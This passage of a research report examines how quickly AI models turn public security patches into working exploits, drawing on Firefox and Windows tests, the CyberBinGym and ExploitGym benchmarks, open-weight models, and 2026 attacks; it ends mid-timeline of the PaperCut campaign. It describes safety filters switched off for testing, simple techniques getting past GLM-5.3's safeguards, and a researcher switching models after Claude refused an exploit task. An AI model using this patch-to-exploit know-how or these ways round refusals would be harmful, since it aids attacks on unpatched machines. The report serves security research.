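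The 18 days matter more than the previous section's small gain from cutting days to hours would suggest, because those calculations started when machines could already install the patch. Before the release, every machine is exposed for each day that an exploit exists, as with a zero-day. For the 18 Firefox patches, the median wait between public fix and release was 19 days. If users then install the update after four days on average, an exploit that takes 19 days to write leaves machines exposed for an average of four days, while one that takes an hour leaves them exposed for almost 23.

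So fast exploit writing does the most damage when a project publishes a fix long before shipping it in a release, even if users update promptly. Mozilla can shorten that delay without any action by users, and it has moved its smaller releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. It used a standalone version of the JavaScript engine. In the full browser, an attacker who takes over the engine usually still has to escape the sandbox, a barrier between web content and the rest of the computer. The test also identified each change as a security fix. Real attackers have to find these fixes among Mozilla's ordinary changes, though they may find a regression test that the models didn't have.

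### Anthropic's test on Windows

The second test covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Every tested model's training data ended before then, so it could not have included the answers. Instead of source code, the models got the old and new binaries, a decompiled copy, a list of the changed functions, Microsoft's short advisory on each flaw, and its public debugging symbols, which restore many function names.

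Mythos Preview crashed the system using 18 of the 21 flaws. Its first crash took 31 minutes, and the slowest took under six hours. The total cost was about $2,200, or roughly $120 per proof of concept. The public models also did well. Opus 4.8 crashed the system using 15 of the flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each did so using 13.

Only Mythos Preview went further. For eight flaws, it built an exploit that raised an ordinary user account to SYSTEM privileges, which give full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 assembled most of the pieces in several runs but never combined them.

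All 21 flaws were local, meaning the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, through a phishing email or another flaw. The researchers also prepared the decompiled files in advance, which took about two hours in total, and supplied scripts that compiled the model's code, ran it on the test machine and reported any crash. Nobody was watching for the attack or trying to stop it, whereas on a company network a crash could alert the security team.

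Even with some hours added for preparation, the exploits would have been ready well within the week that Windows Autopatch typically takes to offer a patch to most devices. An attacker who already has a foothold on a company laptop would have enough time left to use the exploit.

Microsoft's advisories had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have to recalibrate its ratings, which assume human attackers. The 13 proofs of concept are weaker evidence for this than they sound, because a crash doesn't show that a flaw is exploitable. The one full exploit that Xiao and colleagues single out in the lowest category is stronger evidence. The findings still matter to companies that use the ratings to decide which patches can wait.

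### CyberBinGym: compiled programs without a description

Wijayadi and colleagues, whose study came out in November, gave their agents less information. They took 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects, compiled each program before and after the fix, and removed the names and debugging information. The agents received no source code, advisory or description. The median program had about 2,800 functions, and the source changes between the two versions had a median length of 1,003 lines, so the agents often had to find a small security fix among many other changes.

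An agent "recovered" a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it in the old version but not in the new one. Such an input is a proof of concept in the sense used here. To exploit the program, the agent had to attack a copy running as a service on a separate system and read a secret file there. The researchers read the logs and rejected any agent that had cheated to get the secret. They ran the commercial models through trusted-access programs with safeguards disabled.

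| Agent and model | Flaws recovered | Programs exploited | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | $38 | 5.8 hours |

Codex's total bill works out to about $140 for each of its 20 successful exploits. The three agents differed much less in finding the flaw than in exploiting it, as in Anthropic's tests. Of the 22 programs that at least one agent exploited, Claude got no further than a crash on 13 and Kimi on 17.

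Codex exploited 27.5% of the tasks that Wijayadi and colleagues had rated most complex and 15% of those they had rated least complex. The researchers suggest that larger programs may give an attacker more to work with after the first crash, but the groups are too small to establish this.

These results may understate what models can do now. By September, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was using OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra to audit his own software.

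#### How much the patch helped

The researchers ran Codex on 20 tasks with and without the patched version of the program to measure how much the patch helped. With it, Codex recovered 90% of the flaws instead of 55% and exploited 25% of the programs instead of 10%. The patched version helped Codex locate the flaw and let it check that an input crashed only the unpatched one.

The rise from 10% to 25% is a difference of three programs, from two to five, and luck could account for much of it. In another experiment, also on 20 tasks, Codex exploited 11.7% of the programs in an average run and 25% in at least one of three runs. It recovered 68.3% of the flaws in an average run and 90% in at least one of three. The three-run figures match those reported for Codex with the patch. If both experiments used the same 20 tasks, a typical run with the patch exploited only slightly more programs than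 the run without it.

The logs are better evidence that patches help. Of the 26 successful exploits by Codex and Claude, 17 drew directly on differences between the versions. In seven more, the patch influenced the search but didn't reveal the flaw the agent exploited. In four of those, Codex judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for another in the same program.

CyberBinGym tested exploits only against the old version, so some of those other flaws may still exist in the new one. If so, an owner who installed the patch promptly might still be vulnerable to an attack developed with help from the patch.

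Adding a written description made little difference. Codex's exploit rate on 50 tasks was 24% with both versions alone and 20% when it also received a description, a difference within the range of chance. In 2024, by contrast, the GPT-4 agent depended on the description.

#### Does hardening stop the exploits?

Compilers can add protections that detect some kinds of memory corruption or make a program's layout harder to predict. The researchers used a standard set of these protections to rebuild the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, then ran Codex again. It recovered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two of the programs.

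Hardening probably explains only part of the drop from 20 exploits to two. The researchers chose these programs because Codex had exploited each of them once, but Codex is inconsistent. The averages from its repeated runs work out to seven exploits in 60 runs, spread over five programs, none of which it exploited in all three runs. When one run succeeded, another run on the same program succeeded about 29% of the time. At that rate, rerunning the 20 programs without hardening would have reproduced about six exploits. This estimate is based on very few successes, but six is a fairer baseline than 20. Wijayadi and colleagues also acknowledge that chance variation and technical failures in the test contributed to the drop.

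The logs do show protections stopping particular attacks. In one case, Codex's earlier method failed because the program detected the corrupted memory and shut down. In both successful cases, Codex attacked parts of memory that the protections didn't cover.

### Comparing the success rates

Mythos Preview produced exploits for about 40% of patches and GPT-5.6 for 20%, but the tests differed in almost everything besides the model, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview is twice as good.

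| | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows | CyberBinGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
| Form of the patch | Changed source code | Binaries with function names and an advisory | Binaries without names or description |
| Runs per flaw | Three at each stage | Three | One |
| An exploit had to | Read a secret file, on the old version only | Turn an ordinary account into SYSTEM | Read a secret file on a separate system |
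| Proofs of concept | 14 of 18 (78%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Exploits | 8 of 18 (44%) | 8 of 21 (38%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The number of runs alone could explain a large part of the gap, since three attempts roughly doubled Codex's exploit rate. The mix of flaws also matters, because some flaws can crash a program but can't give anyone control of it, and nobody knows how many of CyberBinGym's 100 are of that kind.

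A release may contain many security fixes, and an attacker often needs to exploit only one of the flaws they address. If a model has a 20% chance of exploiting each of ten flaws, and the chances are independent, its chance of exploiting at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that fails on one memory flaw may fail on similar ones for the same reason. Still, a model that fails on most patches can be reliable enough for an attacker who can use any of the flaws.

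### Open-weight models

In June, Xiao and colleagues wrote that a few thousand dollars and access to a model were now the main limits on n-day attacks. Most attackers lacked that access because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and its public models came with safeguards that were switched off for the study. Neither obstacle applies in the same way to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

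The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on.

GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of runs on 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, according to a passage Willison quotes. Mythos Preview did so in 6% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM version, GLM-5.2, never did. With rates this low, the difference between 4% and 6% may mean little. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is more significant. Only this summer, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) picked GLM-5.2 for testing as one of two candidates for the most cyber-capable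 open-weight model.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a finding that Z.ai's model lacks safeguards serves its interests. But Fasano and colleagues also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment. In October, the research group Epoch AI published an experiment similar to Anthropic's Firefox test but with fewer artificial limits.

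Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 used fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to produce attacks on six recent Firefox releases. The computing cost about $1,000. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords or login cookies.

This answers one of the main doubts about the June study, which tested the JavaScript engine outside the browser. It also shows why the rate per release matters, given that GLM-5.3 succeeded on only 4% of runs in Anthropic's benchmark. The two tests use different software, so the figures don't conflict. The researchers still controlled Epoch's experiment, and an attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

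Open weights don't guarantee the same ability. Kimi K3 exploited none of CyberBinGym's programs in the main test, and only one in a smaller test that supplied descriptions of the flaws. But once a capable model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw them. Defenders had about four months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August, when the best tool for this work was hard for outsiders to get.

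### When a rumor is enough

All these tests start with a patch, but an agent may not need one. In CyberBinGym's comparison, Codex recovered 11 of 20 flaws when it had only the old version of the program and knew little more than that the program contained a flaw.

A case from August 2026 suggests the same about real software. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, posted a fix for an OCaml web library called cohttp. The security newsletter tl;dr sec identified the flaw as a path traversal, which lets a specially written web address reach a server's private files. Willison reported that within about ten minutes of the fix being posted, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving requests that attempted this kind of attack. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code.

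He then tested whether an attacker could have started even earlier. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his own agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He used the model DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task. An attacker who had heard about the flaw through a chat channel could therefore have used it as a zero-day, before any fix was public.

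The two parts of this story support each other less than they seem to. The requests came after a public fix, so at most they are evidence that someone read the patch quickly. Automated scanners also try path traversal on websites all the time, so a burst of such requests ten minutes after a fix could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's test is better evidence that a hint can be enough. But he already knew the answer, so he could easily have given the agent a better hint than a real rumor would contain. Path traversal is also one of the simpler kinds of flaw, so it would be a mistake to expect the same result for a flaw in the Windows kernel.

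A leak in October raised a similar concern about more widely used software. The identifiers of two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, began to circulate without technical details on October 20, two days before the fix was due. One of the security firms that had reported the flaws then accidentally published a video of its proof of concept, which revealed a little more. According to Willison, PHP moved its release forward a day, to October 21, but exploits were already circulating the night before. The PHP Foundation said the video sped up work on proofs of concept. Its account doesn't establish whether AI wrote any of them, and skilled people might have written them from the same clues.

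Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping a flaw quiet while the maintainers write and test a fix. If a rough description is enough to build an exploit with AI, each additional person who knows about the flaw and each extra day before the release pose a greater risk. Maintainers also have more flaws to handle. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said that his project had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three quarters contained something worth looking at.

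Craig-Wood also said that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days, so he has to release fixes before the number exists. Delays like this add more false zero-days to any statistic that counts from the CVE record, and could by themselves make the average time to exploit fall further.

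## What capability benchmarks leave out

Most claims about how well AI models can hack are based on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that models attempt under controlled conditions. Developers can run the same tasks on every new model, so the scores are easy to compare. Critics object that the scores leave out most of what determines harm, including how many real machines are still unpatched when an attacker gets an exploit working.

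### What the tests score

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. An AI agent gets a written description of a flaw and the program's code from before the fix. It must find an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one, so CyberGym scores proofs of concept. The programs contain extra checks, called sanitizers, that force a crash when a memory error occurs. The best agents solved about 20% of the tasks in 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, had reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

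*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 web applications with critical flaws. An agent succeeds if it reaches any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. At first, agents solved at most 13%, even with a description of the flaw and five attempts. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the tasks, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of self-improving security agents. That score comes from the benchmark's first version, and later audits found problems with its grading. OpenAI has since stopped using CVE-Bench in its own testing because the scores are close to the maximum.

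*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn a crash into an attack. Agents receive an input that already triggers a flaw and must build an exploit that runs unauthorized code on the target. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. By default, several standard protections are off and the agent has two hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%).

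By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It ran on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark and without a time limit, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Some of the tasks can't be solved, because their flaws can't give anyone control of the program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's designers estimated that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable. On that estimate, Astra solved about two thirds of the solvable tasks.

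*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 V8 flaws, with the standard protections on and the patch provided. An agent earns credit for each of 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test. Astra now scores 100%.

Part of that perfect score may come from memory. In one run, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one it recalled, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the newer test also includes attacks on official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may not be exploitable.

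The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whole attacks on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a small company network that a person would need about 20 hours and 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

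| Test | Target | Protections | Active defenders | Role of time | Recent top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Program from before the fix | Irrelevant, since a crash is enough | None | Not scored | 85.6% |
| CVE-Bench | Vulnerable web application | Only the application's own | None | Not scored | 90% |
| ExploitGym | Program from before the fix | Off by default | None | Two-hour limit in the original test | 42.4% |
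| ExploitBench | V8 from before the fix | On | None | Limit of 300 turns | 100%, or 39.0% on newer flaws |
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended network | Few | None | Limit on computing budget | 3 of 10 full takeovers (April) |

AISI has since built harder networks. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models breached it in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.

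### Epoch AI's combined index

Models quickly reach the maximum score on single benchmarks, so Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. A model on the trend line would have reached the same score in about November instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

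The index helped settle an argument about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of their benchmarks were nearly saturated. Much of the released version's lead comes from four harder sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks, and Anthropic's own benchmark of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency).

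Nearly all the benchmarks in the index test attack skills, mainly exploit building. Only one is explicitly about defense, a Microsoft benchmark that tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks. Epoch AI also found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws but less clearly better at finding them.

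The index doesn't account for how quickly owners patch their machines. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that if such models became widely available, owners would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That is plausible, but a seven-month lead in test scores isn't enough to establish it. Estimating the increase would also require knowing how many machines are unpatched and how many attackers would use the model.

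### Does a high score mean more harm?

Before most of these benchmarks existed, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) of Cisco objected in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many papers treat a completed task as direct evidence of risk. A proper risk assessment would also estimate how often attackers would use the capability and how much damage each use would do.

The main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by 2023, yet the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in phishing that year. Another monitoring group saw attacks fall sharply after a free domain-name service shut down. If the shutdown caused the drop, phishing gangs may have been limited more by the supply of web addresses than by the quality of their emails, and a benchmark for email writing would have missed the main constraint.

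Lukošiūtė and Swanda list seven factors that affect real-world risk, including cost, required skill and the attackers' goals. How long victims take to patch isn't on the list, but their objection extends to it easily:

1. An attacker can harm only a machine that is open to the attack.
2. Benchmarks supply an open machine.
3. Real machines stay open for very different lengths of time.
4. So benchmark scores do not track harm.

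The argument about patching covers only some of the harm that AI could do. Patching limits attacks that use n-days, but a zero-day works on every machine that runs the affected software, and a thief with a stolen password can log in to a fully patched machine.

Most benchmarks give the agent a target that is still vulnerable. CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all rebuild software as it was before the fix, and the CVE-Bench team left out any flaw it couldn't reproduce. Wang and colleagues included an optional setting in CyberGym to imitate the patch gap, the period when a fix exists but few owners have installed it. In this setting the agent also receives the patch, but the length of the gap doesn't affect the score.

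Some newer tests contain no planted flaws. FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular, uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra also found several zero-days, but it solved none of the hardest challenges and never broke into a fully hardened target. In at least one case, the test setup also had the browser's sandbox turned off.

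In an even more realistic test, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser without hints about where to look. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some production protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Patching quickly would not have protected owners from this attack because no patch existed.

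The differences in how long machines stay open are well established, as the Qualys figures for laptops and routers showed.

If two models are equally fast and attack the same products, slow patching helps both equally, and the one with the higher score remains more dangerous. The order can change if they are good at attacking different products. Suppose model A can exploit 40% of browser flaws and model B can exploit 25% of router flaws. If 10% of the browsers and 70% of the routers are still unpatched when the attacks start, model A can get into an average of 4% of browsers per flaw, and model B can get into 17.5% of routers.

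The record so far suggests only a loose connection between benchmark scores and real-world exploitation. The best CVE-Bench score rose from 13% to 90% between March 2025 and February 2026. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication was flat from 2024 to 2025, then ran at twice that pace in the first half of 2026. Patching delays can't explain why the count stayed flat, because it includes any flaw that attackers used, however few machines were vulnerable. Most attackers may not have had access to the best models, or they may have had enough exploits already.

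Scores can therefore rank models that attack the same products but can't show how much damage a model would do, which is a narrower conclusion than the argument's.

### Protections, alarms and single attempts

Patching delay is one of several factors the scores leave out, and some of the others have larger effects. Wang and colleagues reran every successful ExploitGym attack with the standard protections turned on.

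| Model | Solved without protections | Still solved with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models | 38 | 0 |

Part of the drop is probably chance, as in CyberBinGym's hardening test, but the protections clearly matter. In one case, GPT-5.4 built a complete V8 exploit from a flaw that caused crashes only in a version made for developers. With the protections back on, the exploit no longer worked.

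Most of these tests don't penalize failed attempts. An ExploitGym agent can reset the target and start again, and an ExploitBench agent can submit as many attempts as its turns allow. In a real attack, a failed attempt can crash the program and alert the owner. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that a real attacker may get only one chance, so a reliable exploit is much more valuable than one that works occasionally.

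Models also seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at building exploits. In a separate set of Irregular's tests, Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for Sol, and 52% at evasion, up from 51%. The test sets are small, but the results suggest that having people monitor a network would protect it more than the exploit benchmarks imply.

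The ExploitGym results also depend on special access to the model, through programs that switch off the safety filters. When the researchers turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. The researchers used ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would work against someone trying to get around them.

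Other features of the benchmarks make the scores too low. Mythos Preview took control of the target in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but 69 of these count as failures because it used a different flaw from the assigned one, even though either flaw would serve a criminal. Many of the unassigned flaws may already be fixed in newer versions of the software, so they would help mainly against owners who are several updates behind.

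### Who supplies the missing information

Benchmark designers can reasonably reply that their job is to measure capability, and that a threat model should describe who might attack, which systems they would choose and what would stand in their way. If a benchmark included current patching speeds, a model's score would change whenever system owners patched faster or slower, even if the model stayed the same. But this division of labor works only if somebody does add the missing information.

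In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided each into stages, identified the ones that require the most time, money or skill, and proposed testing how much AI reduces those requirements.

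This would catch the problem with phishing emails, because making an easy stage easier hardly changes the total effort. It is less useful for patching delays, because the proposed measurements all describe the attacker: the time a model takes, its success rate, the skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on more targets. Rodriguez and colleagues give WannaCry as an example of a high-impact attack, but AI could hardly have made it easier to get an exploit that WannaCry's creators downloaded. The damage depended on how many owners hadn't patched their computers.

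OpenAI's safety framework sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why Astra became the first model to get this rating. The evidence included its ExploitBench score and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system.

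Patching delay is irrelevant to the zero-day part of this threshold. The objection applies more to ExploitBench, which uses flaws that already have patches and is therefore indirect evidence about zero-days. The expert tests are more direct evidence, but they covered only two targets, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. Erring on the side of caution seems reasonable because the rating mainly delayed Astra's release and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

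OpenAI also considers three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that attackers need. These factors again describe only the attacker. Unless the attack uses a zero-day, patching speed matters greatly in the first two scenarios, because a self-spreading attack needs many vulnerable machines and industrial equipment is slow to patch.

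Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April mainly because of its own tests, in which the model searched for new flaws and built exploits for them. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure what the model could do. They later treated results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym as further evidence that exploit writing will soon take much less expertise. The benchmarks support that claim fairly well, but it covers only who will be able to write exploits, not how many victims there would be.

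AISI is the most careful about the limits of its results. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also advised organizations to install security updates regularly. But AISI didn't estimate how many real networks resemble The Last Ones, and that number is needed to forecast harm from its result.

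None of these methods uses a patch adoption curve, even though the data exist.

### A score that counts the machines still open

A simple way to include deployment lag is to multiply each success by the share of machines still unpatched when the exploit is ready:

lag-aware score = (sum of S(T) over all solved tasks) / number of tasks

Here S is the patch adoption curve and T is the time the model took to build the exploit. A task the model doesn't solve adds nothing. The table gives S(T) for the 2025 Qualys curve and for the two invented groups from earlier sections.

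| Exploit ready after | Qualys curve | Patched at 7% a day | Patched at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 84% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 5 days | 69% | 70% | 95% |
| 30 days | 29% | 11% | 74% |
| 90 days | 12% | 0.1% | 40% |

Suppose a model exploits 40% of the flaws in a benchmark and takes six hours for each. On the Qualys curve, its lag-aware score is 34%. A human expert who exploits 60% of the flaws but needs 30 days for each scores only 17%, even though the human would rank first on the ordinary score.

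The adjustment changes the scores of today's best models much less. Mythos Preview's successes in the original ExploitGym test took 55 minutes on average, so its score would fall from 17.5% to 14.9%. GPT-5.5 was about as fast, and its score would fall from 13.4% to 11.4%. Nearly all of this drop comes from the 15% of machines that owners had patched before the Qualys curve begins, rather than from patching during the hour of work.

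Turning on the protections, by contrast, cut Mythos Preview's score to 5.0%. So if a model finishes within hours and the attacker attacks immediately, a benchmark that ignores protections is much more misleading than one that ignores patching.

Attackers often don't attack as soon as a patch is released. They may need time to get access to the model, choose victims or find a way into the network. If the attack starts 30 days after the patch, only 29% of machines are still unpatched on the Qualys curve, and Mythos Preview's figure falls from 17.5% to 5.1%. That reduction is about as large as the one the protections produce.

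#### Errors in both directions

An ordinary benchmark score overstates the danger to products that update quickly. If attacks start on day 30, a score of 40% corresponds to about 5% for the group patched at 7% a day and 30% for the group patched at 1%. Discounting every score by the Qualys average would reduce the 40% to 12%, more than double the correct figure for the fast group and less than half the correct figure for the slow one.

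This adjustment can only lower a score, since S(T) is never above 100%. An unadjusted score can still be too low for slowly patched products, because benchmarks have time limits. An exploit that takes ten days counts as a failure in a test with a two-hour limit, but on day ten 90% of the slow group would still be unpatched, compared with 48% of the fast group. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks with no clear sign of leveling off, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped improving after half an hour.

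Slow patching also gives attackers time for more attempts. If each run had a 5% chance of success and the runs were independent, an attacker who made one attempt a day would have a 95% chance of success within 60 days. The real chance is lower, because runs on the same flaw aren't really independent and some flaws can't be exploited at all. Even so, routers are patched slowly enough that an attacker can fail for weeks and still find vulnerable targets, while browsers are patched too quickly for that.

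None of the four exploit and crash benchmarks has a category for routers or medical devices, where patching is slowest. ExploitBench consists entirely of flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, which updates itself. CVE-Bench covers only free, open-source web applications, and ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. A model that scores high on these tests could be good or bad at attacking routers and medical devices.

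Even a single flaw may need several adjustments, because different programs can contain the same code. Besides Chrome, V8 is part of Node.js, which runs on many servers, and of desktop programs such as Slack and Discord. Each has to include the V8 fix in its own update, so a V8 exploit that is nearly useless against Chrome after two weeks could still work on another program.

#### Weaknesses of the adjusted score

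The lag-aware score describes one moment. After six hours, quickly and slowly patched machines are almost equally vulnerable, so they get nearly the same score, although the slowly patched ones will stay vulnerable for months longer. The exposure measure described earlier captures that difference. A benchmark could partly capture it by reporting the lag-aware score for attacks that start after a day, a month and three months.

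The Qualys curve is also a poor match for benchmark flaws, because it covers only KEV-listed flaws and starts when they are listed. Most flaws in CyberGym or ExploitGym have probably never been used in an attack, and owners would fix them more slowly than KEV-listed ones. A fair calculation would use a separate curve for each product, starting on the day the patch is released, and few such curves are public.

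T is hard to measure with benchmarks because they give agents a head start. ExploitGym provides an input that triggers the flaw, but an attacker who has only the patch would first have to find one, and T should include the time that takes. For the best models that time may be short, since Anthropic's n-day study found that Mythos Preview could often go from a patch to a crash within hours.

ExploitBench limits the number of turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action, such as running a command. Lee and Brumley chose turns over time because a time limit would penalize a model if its provider's servers were slow that day. That is fair for comparing models, but an attacker using the slow servers still loses that time. Turn limits can also distort scores. On the V8 flaws from June to August, Sol scored 5.5% under the 300-turn limit and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.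 Lee and Brumley record elapsed time as a diagnostic, so adding a lag-aware score to ExploitBench would mainly require patching data for Chrome and the other programs that contain V8.

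## What attackers and defenders did in 2026

Faster exploit writing increases harm only if a shortage of exploits was limiting attackers. Security researchers disagree about whether it was, and the attacks of 2026 provide some evidence for both views.

### Were attackers short of exploits?

Besides writing an exploit, an attacker has to find machines that lack the patch, break in without setting off an alarm, and turn the access into money or intelligence. The slowest step limits the number of victims. Suppose that each month a ransomware group writes two exploits, each enough for 100 break-ins, but has only enough staff to extort ten victims. If AI lets the group write 20 exploits, it will still extort only ten. But if a group with the same staff had nobody who could write exploits, AI could increase its victims from zero to ten.

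Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic believe that scarce expertise was the main limit on n-day attacks, and the history of the two PHP flaws that leaked in October supports this view. Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that the flaws had been in PHP's code for years before an OpenAI-funded audit in August 2026 used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit them. Researchers at Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, thought frontier models had made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working exploit, according to Cross (2026) in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*. PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, so if skilled exploit writers had been plentiful, one of them would probably have found a way to exploit the flaws sooner.

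The opposing view is that attackers already had more exploits than they could use. Flashpoint's counts support this view, because far more flaws had exploit code than were under attack. A gang with plenty of unused exploits would benefit more from better ways to find victims, avoid detection or get paid than from new exploits.

Both views can be right about different attackers. Intelligence agencies employ exploit writers, while many criminals wait for somebody to publish code. Even if attackers already have enough exploits, AI can increase harm by doing other parts of an attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who used a DeepSeek model to select targets and make decisions as well as to write code.

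Attackers should exploit a wider range of flaws if AI mainly supplies expertise they lacked, and reach more victims with each flaw if it mainly supplies labor. VulnCheck recorded a faster pace of early exploitation in the first half of 2026, which fits the expertise explanation, although attackers also had many more new flaws to choose from. The best-documented attack of the year fits the labor explanation better.

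### The PaperCut campaign

On August 27, 2026, PaperCut warned customers that attackers were exploiting its software, which many schools and universities use to track and charge for printing. Information from a university customer had helped the company reproduce the problem, according to Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026). PaperCut released emergency patches the same day, but the first attacks were zero-day attacks because they began before a patch was available.

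Four days later, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began building an exploit from the patch. GreyNoise, which runs decoy sensors that attract attacks, published a timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker downloads PaperCut's advisory and the software from before and after the patch |
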